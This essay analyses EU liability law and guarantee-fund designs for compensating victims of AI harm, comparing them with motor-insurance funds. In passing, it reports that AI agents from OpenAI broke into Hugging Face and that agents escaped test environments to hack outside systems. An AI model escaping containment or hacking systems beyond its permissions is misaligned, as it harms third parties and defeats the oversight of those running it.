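The Commission did not take up this plan. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that mostly concerned evidence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a fault had caused the harm. These rules would have helped victims win lawsuits, including those where the new product liability rules don't help, but would not have helped them collect from a defendant who had no money.

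On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it intended to withdraw its proposal for an AI liability directive. The Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). Poland, which held the Council presidency at the time, had expressed interest in continuing the work, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025 with a notice in the Official Journal. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) traces the withdrawal to a Commission meeting that July.

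A year later, members of the European Parliament were asking for the proposal to be reinstated. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal in a debate on 22 October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that he blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" and said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had objected in an interview that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating anyone.

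The debate split the parties that support the Commission's president (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak called for a law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. That summer, agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also linked the renewed interest in liability to incidents with AI agents, including some during testing.

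### What the Product Liability Directive allows

The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, in 2024. It applies to products that come onto the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable without fault for defective products, and the definition of a product now includes software. As the expert group had recommended, a manufacturer also remains liable for defects that appear later through software or updates under its control.

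The EU adopted some of the group's ideas on evidence. Under its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. The recitals extend this presumption to products that lack logging equipment required by EU or national law. They also explain that a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a hacker exploited a vulnerability that made the product defective. Victims of hacking may therefore be able to sue the manufacturer even if nobody finds the hacker.

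Some victims will still go uncompensated. The Product Liability Directive keeps a defence that the expert group wanted to restrict, under which a manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Other manufacturers will be liable but bankrupt. Article 8(5) permits member states to compensate victims in both situations through existing national sectoral schemes or new ones, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

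| | Article 10, Motor Insurance Directive | Article 8(5), Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The vehicle is unidentified or uninsured | Nobody can be held liable under the Directive, or those liable are insolvent or no longer exist |
| Duty or option | Every state must have a fund | States may use or create a scheme |
| Funding | Usually a levy on motor insurance | Preferably not public revenue |
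| Harm covered | Personal injury and property damage, at least up to the minimum cover, with some exceptions for property | Injury, and loss of private property or data, caused by a defective product; no minimum amount |

Article 8(5) is broader than Article 10 in one respect, since a scheme under it can pay even if nobody is liable. Suppose a home-care robot drops a patient because of a defect that nobody could have discovered. She has no claim against the manufacturer under the Directive, but her country could still choose to compensate her.

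Article 8(5) gives a victim nothing to enforce if her country has no compensation scheme. It sets no minimum payment and does not provide for a levy or for recourse. It states a preference for schemes not funded by public revenue, but Recital 41 lets each state choose between public and private revenue, so a government could still pay for one from taxes.

The permission in Article 8(5) may add little. Recital 11 already places schemes outside the liability system, such as health insurance and social security, beyond the Directive's scope, and notes that some states compensate people for harm from medicines that were not defective. A state could probably have set up a no-fault scheme for AI on that basis. But Article 8(5) removes any doubt about schemes for defective products, which is useful because the Directive otherwise forbids states from providing more or less protection than it does.

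These rules leave much harm uncovered, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. The Product Liability Directive entitles only natural persons to compensation, so a company cannot claim under it for its own losses. Even if an injured individual made a claim, the defendant might argue that a model still in testing had not reached the market or entered service. The Directive also does not require AI developers or operators to carry insurance. Under the expert group's plan, compulsory insurance had to come before any fund modelled on Article 10.

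## Which parts of the motor model would work for AI

A guarantee fund on the motor model needs compulsory insurance behind it, and compulsory insurance needs an identifiable unit to cover. In motor insurance that unit is the car, which has a number plate and an entry in a register. AI has no equally obvious unit. One model can run in thousands of companies at once. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) may run for ten minutes and start several copies of itself in that time.

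### What the law would count

Lawmakers could require insurance for each model, agent, operator or deployment (one organisation's use of a system for a particular purpose). Few companies develop large models, so a duty to insure models would be simple to enforce. But the insurer would have to set one price for everything customers do with a model, from correcting essays to controlling cranes. Agents are too numerous and short-lived to register one by one. A duty on every operator would apply even to a café that takes bookings through a chatbot.

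AI deployments are the closest equivalent to cars. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and (compulsory) insurance*, recommend attaching the duty to insure to one activity and placing it on the party who controls that activity. Motor law works this way. The victim of an automated car claims from the car's insurer, which then works out whether a software company should reimburse it. Faure and Li criticised the European Parliament's 2020 plan because several parties might each have had to insure the same system.

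A law could, for example, ban delivery robots from public pavements unless each has an insurance policy and a number plate. This would require a new law, because the Motor Insurance Directive does not treat a robot with a top speed of 6 km/h as a vehicle. Such a rule is much harder to write for software, because people ask general-purpose assistants about chest pain even though nobody deployed those assistants to give medical advice.

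### Proving that AI was involved

After a hit-and-run, the pedestrian does not know whose car hit her, but her injuries and the witnesses leave little doubt that it was a car. Faure and Li suggest that a guarantee fund may similarly have to pay when an AI application caused the damage but nobody can tell which one. An example would be a delivery robot that knocks someone down and drives on.

Harm done through software often does not show whether an AI caused it. Suppose an intruder breaks into a clinic's computers and changes the doses in patients' records. The intruder could be an AI agent, a person, or a person using an AI tool, and all three might leave the same traces. A fund for harm from unidentified AI could not tell whether it had to pay the claim.

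Researchers have proposed identifiers for agents, somewhat like number plates, that would let others trace an agent to its operator. A bank could refuse to deal with agents that had no identifier, and the identifier could also show whether the operator was insured. This would help when an honest operator's agent causes harm, but a dishonest operator would remove or forge the identifier, as criminals do with number plates. An agent without an identifier would also be harder to spot than a car without plates, because it can pass for a person.

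Open-weight models make tracing harder still. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can run it on their own computers without identifiers or logs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model for five years after its release. Victims could then sue the developer even if nobody found the person who ran the model, but they would still have to show which model caused the harm.

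Fraud is another difficulty. Motor law lets states refuse property claims involving unidentified vehicles, and fraud would be more tempting with AI, since anyone who had deleted their own files could blame an unknown agent. A fund could limit its cover for unidentified AI to serious injuries with physical evidence, which in practice would mostly be injuries from robots.

### Whether insurers would sell the cover

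Faure and Li base their case for compulsory insurance on the risk of insolvency. Suppose a start-up owns EUR 200,000 and its robot could cause EUR 5 million of harm. The start-up cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent or insure against the other EUR 4.8 million of harm. An insurer that had to pay the whole sum would charge more to cover a dangerous robot and insist on precautions.

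They therefore support a duty only where an activity can cause serious damage and the liable party may be unable to pay. The "high-risk" category in the EU's AI Act is a poor guide to such activities because it includes recruitment software, which can treat applicants unfairly but is unlikely to bankrupt an employer.

Insurers must also be able to price the risk. In the simplest case, the premium is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of EUR 500,000 of harm costs EUR 500 to insure. Motor insurers can estimate both figures from decades of accident data. Insurers of a new technology may have to guess, and they then charge extra for the uncertainty or refuse cover. Unsettled liability law also makes the risk harder to estimate.

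Faure and Li expected many insurers to be reluctant to cover AI, and some have since become more cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business whose insurer adopts them may lose cover it assumed it had. Insurers can still sell separate AI policies, however, and would then at least price the AI risk separately.

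Like the expert group, Faure and Li would accept other security instead of insurance, such as bank guarantees, a company's own reserves, or mutual arrangements like those shipowners use to share the cost of oil pollution. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon disaster, but could pay enormous damages from its own resources.

This flexibility would make a fund harder to finance. A company with a bank guarantee pays no premium on which to charge a levy, so lawmakers would have to charge it on another basis, perhaps the amount of security or the number of robots.

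### Few premiums and many claims at once

A new fund would also have few contributors. Suppose AI operators in one country pay EUR 50 million a year for compulsory insurance, while motorists pay EUR 10 billion. Both figures are invented. Leaving out running costs and recoveries, the levy formula gives these rates for claims at the motor minimum of EUR 6.45 million per accident:

| Claims in the year | Levy on AI premiums | Levy on motor premiums |
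|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 38.7% | 0.19% |

An operator with a premium of EUR 10,000 would owe nothing in a quiet year and EUR 3,870 in a bad one. The fund could even out these payments by building a reserve or spreading the cost of a bad year over several later ones. A government could also let the existing motor fund pay for robot accidents. One such claim would add about EUR 0.19 to a motor premium of EUR 300. Few drivers would notice, but they would be subsidising robot companies, so a loan from the motor fund would be fairer.

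AI claims may also arrive together. Car accidents are mostly independent of each other, so a motor fund can predict next year's claims fairly well from this year's. A faulty update, however, can cause every robot with the same software to make the same mistake at the same time. If 200 uninsured robots each caused EUR 100,000 of harm, the fund would owe EUR 20 million, or 40% of the AI premiums in the example. That many robots could easily be uninsured at once, since a company might insure its whole fleet under one policy and let it lapse.

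In *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Channon and Marson (2021) expect hackers to affect whole fleets that run the same software version, and propose a national guarantee fund for the victims. Insurers normally buy reinsurance against very large losses, but it may pay only if the losses from one event exceed a threshold. The law firm Browne Jacobson (2024) warned that reinsurers might treat each hacked vehicle as a separate incident. An insurer could then have hundreds of claims, none large enough to reach the threshold.

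### Harm that the cover would miss

Injuries and property damage fit the motor model well, because courts have long experience of valuing a broken pelvis or a wrecked car. Other losses fit less well. If an AI agent sells a customer's shares by mistake, the customer can calculate his loss from his account statement, but the same error could affect thousands of accounts. If a recruitment system rejects an applicant because of her age, her loss is difficult to value, since nobody knows whether she would otherwise have got the job.

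Faure and Li give discrimination by an online advertising system as an example of a risk that insurers would struggle to predict. A fund that copied the motor cover would not compensate a customer or applicant for such discrimination. This is a serious limitation because much of the harm that software could cause is not physical.

### An uninsured automated vehicle

The Motor Insurance Directive defines a vehicle without mentioning a driver, so an automated car needs insurance like any other. If it is uninsured, the guarantee fund must compensate the people it injures. Those people still need a claim under national law, and if that law requires fault, there may be no driver to blame.

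British law shows how this protection can fail. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that a 2018 Act made insurers directly liable for accidents that automated vehicles cause while driving themselves. The insurers can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. But if the vehicle is uninsured, the victim has no insurer to claim from.

In a 2022 report, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales noted that the Motor Insurers' Bureau does not cover claims under the Act. The bureau's agreements require an uninsured or untraced "driver", according to the New Law Journal, and a self-driving car may not have one. The commissions recommended compensating the victims this leaves out, but they were still not covered in 2024, according to Browne Jacobson. In December 2025 the government was still collecting evidence on insurance for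 automated vehicles through *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

### A hijacked vehicle

Japan has a government programme, financed by a levy on compulsory motor insurance, that compensates victims of uninsured, stolen and unidentified cars. In March 2018 a study group at the transport ministry, MLIT, concluded that the programme should also pay victims of hacked automated vehicles. It reasoned that a hacker, like a thief, takes control of the car away from the owner, who is then generally not liable, so the owner's compulsory insurance does not pay.

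The study group allowed for recourse against the manufacturer if a defect let the hacker in. Owners might also be liable if they had neglected necessary security measures, much as they can be for leaving the key in the ignition in a public place. This was a recommendation, not a law, but Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) still presents it as the Japanese approach. These victims can claim from the programme while the government pursues the manufacturer.

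Courts in the EU could apply the stolen-car rule to a car hacked remotely, but the outcome may depend on the hacker's intent. If the Court of Justice follows Advocate General Medina's advice on deliberate killing, the Motor Insurance Directive would probably not cover an attack in which a hacker steers a car into a crowd, but it might still cover a crash the hacker caused by accident.

English courts have taken a broader view. Channon and Marson quote a 1964 judgment in which the Court of Appeal held that compulsory insurance must cover even "a murderous use" of a vehicle. This is clearly better for victims, since their injuries are the same whatever the hacker intended.

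### Agents that hack other systems

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. A guarantee fund would have had no role, because the operators were known and could pay. The victims' main problem would be establishing liability.

The fund would pay only if the law had required the operator to have insurance and the operator had none. It would cover any harm within its scope, then try to recover the money from the operator. It would have a much better chance of doing so with a large AI company than with a typical uninsured driver. If an unknown person ran similar agents on a rented server, the fund would be more useful, but the victims would first have to prove that AI was involved.

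### Funds that do not depend on insurance

Several proposals would not need an insurance market. One in the legal literature is a fund for physical and mental injuries caused by high-risk AI systems, as the AI Act defines them. Victims would not have to prove that the system was defective. Providers would finance the fund, and distributors would pay where the provider was outside the EU. Covering only high-risk systems keeps the cost down but can produce odd results. A patient injured by a surgical robot could claim, while someone injured after following a general-purpose chatbot's advice probably could not.

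Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme modelled on those for vaccine injuries. It would cover harm from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision and with some legal exemptions. Tran argues that the state should help to pay because it helps to create the risk by designing and supervising these tests. The argument is persuasive for sandboxes but gives taxpayers no similar reason to pay for harm from products already on the market.

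*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes AI guarantee schemes inspired by those that protect bank depositors and investors. The schemes would pay when victims cannot establish liability because the harm was unforeseeable, or when a lawsuit would be too complex or expensive. The AI industry would contribute in advance, with riskier companies paying more. It is hard to see how a scheme could calculate contributions for harm that nobody can foresee. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also thought a crisis large enough to exhaust such a scheme was very unlikely, but that assumption is less safe now that so many businesses rely on the same few models.

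*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one leading AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of the damage, the others would have to cover the rest. Friedman bases this on the American system in which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor.

| Design | Trigger | Who pays | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor guarantee fund | Unidentified or uninsured vehicle | Usually insured drivers, through a levy | Remains, and the fund can take recourse |
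| High-risk AI fund | Physical or mental injury from a high-risk system | Providers or distributors | Remains for property and financial loss; the fund might get recourse for injuries |
| Tran | Harm from supervised testing | The state | Not yet decided |
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | Liability impossible or very hard to establish | The AI industry, in advance | Victims give it up if they accept an award |
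| Friedman | Catastrophe that the responsible company cannot fully pay for | Other leading AI companies | Remains |

All of these designs still require someone to establish that AI caused the harm. Under a no-fault scheme, the victim does not have to prove that a diagnostic system was defective, but someone must still decide whether the system's mistake or the disease caused her injury.

### Whether a fund would make companies careless

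The main objection to such funds is that companies will take less care if someone else pays for their mistakes. Erdélyi and Erdélyi themselves accept that no-fault schemes which replace lawsuits encourage carelessness. The danger is greatest if the victim gives up the right to sue and the fund cannot recover its payout from the company, which then pays only its regular contribution.

When the company is liable and solvent, recourse largely answers the objection that a fund weakens incentives for safety, because the company still has to reimburse the fund. Recourse achieves as little against a bankrupt start-up as against a penniless driver. When nobody is liable, the fund has nobody to recover money from, so it has to encourage safety through the contributions it charges.

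Contributions can encourage companies to be careful only if careful companies pay less. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue from AI. These figures are easy to obtain, but they mostly measure size, so a careful company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Accident records would be a better basis once there are enough of them.

Friedman also expects companies that share each other's losses to watch each other and share safety tools. Large American law firms already insure one another through mutual organisations, even though they compete. AI companies may be less willing to let rivals inspect their unreleased models, so they might pay their share but learn little about the risks.

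The Future of Life Institute's bill relies on liability alone. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than USD 1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Each such developer that contributed to the model could have to pay the full amount, and could then seek a share from the others.

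The bill neither requires insurance nor creates a fund. It mentions insurance only in its findings, which describe harm too great for any victim or downstream company to "absorb or insure against". The harm could also be too great for the developer. If the developer could pay only USD 20 billion towards USD 50 billion of harm, and no other developer had contributed to the model, the victims would be USD 30 billion short. Friedman's scheme could cover that shortfall, and he designed it to work with any underlying liability law.

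Neither the bill nor Friedman's scheme would help a pedestrian knocked down by an uninsured delivery robot, because her accident is far too small for either. But it closely resembles the accidents that motor guarantee funds already handle.
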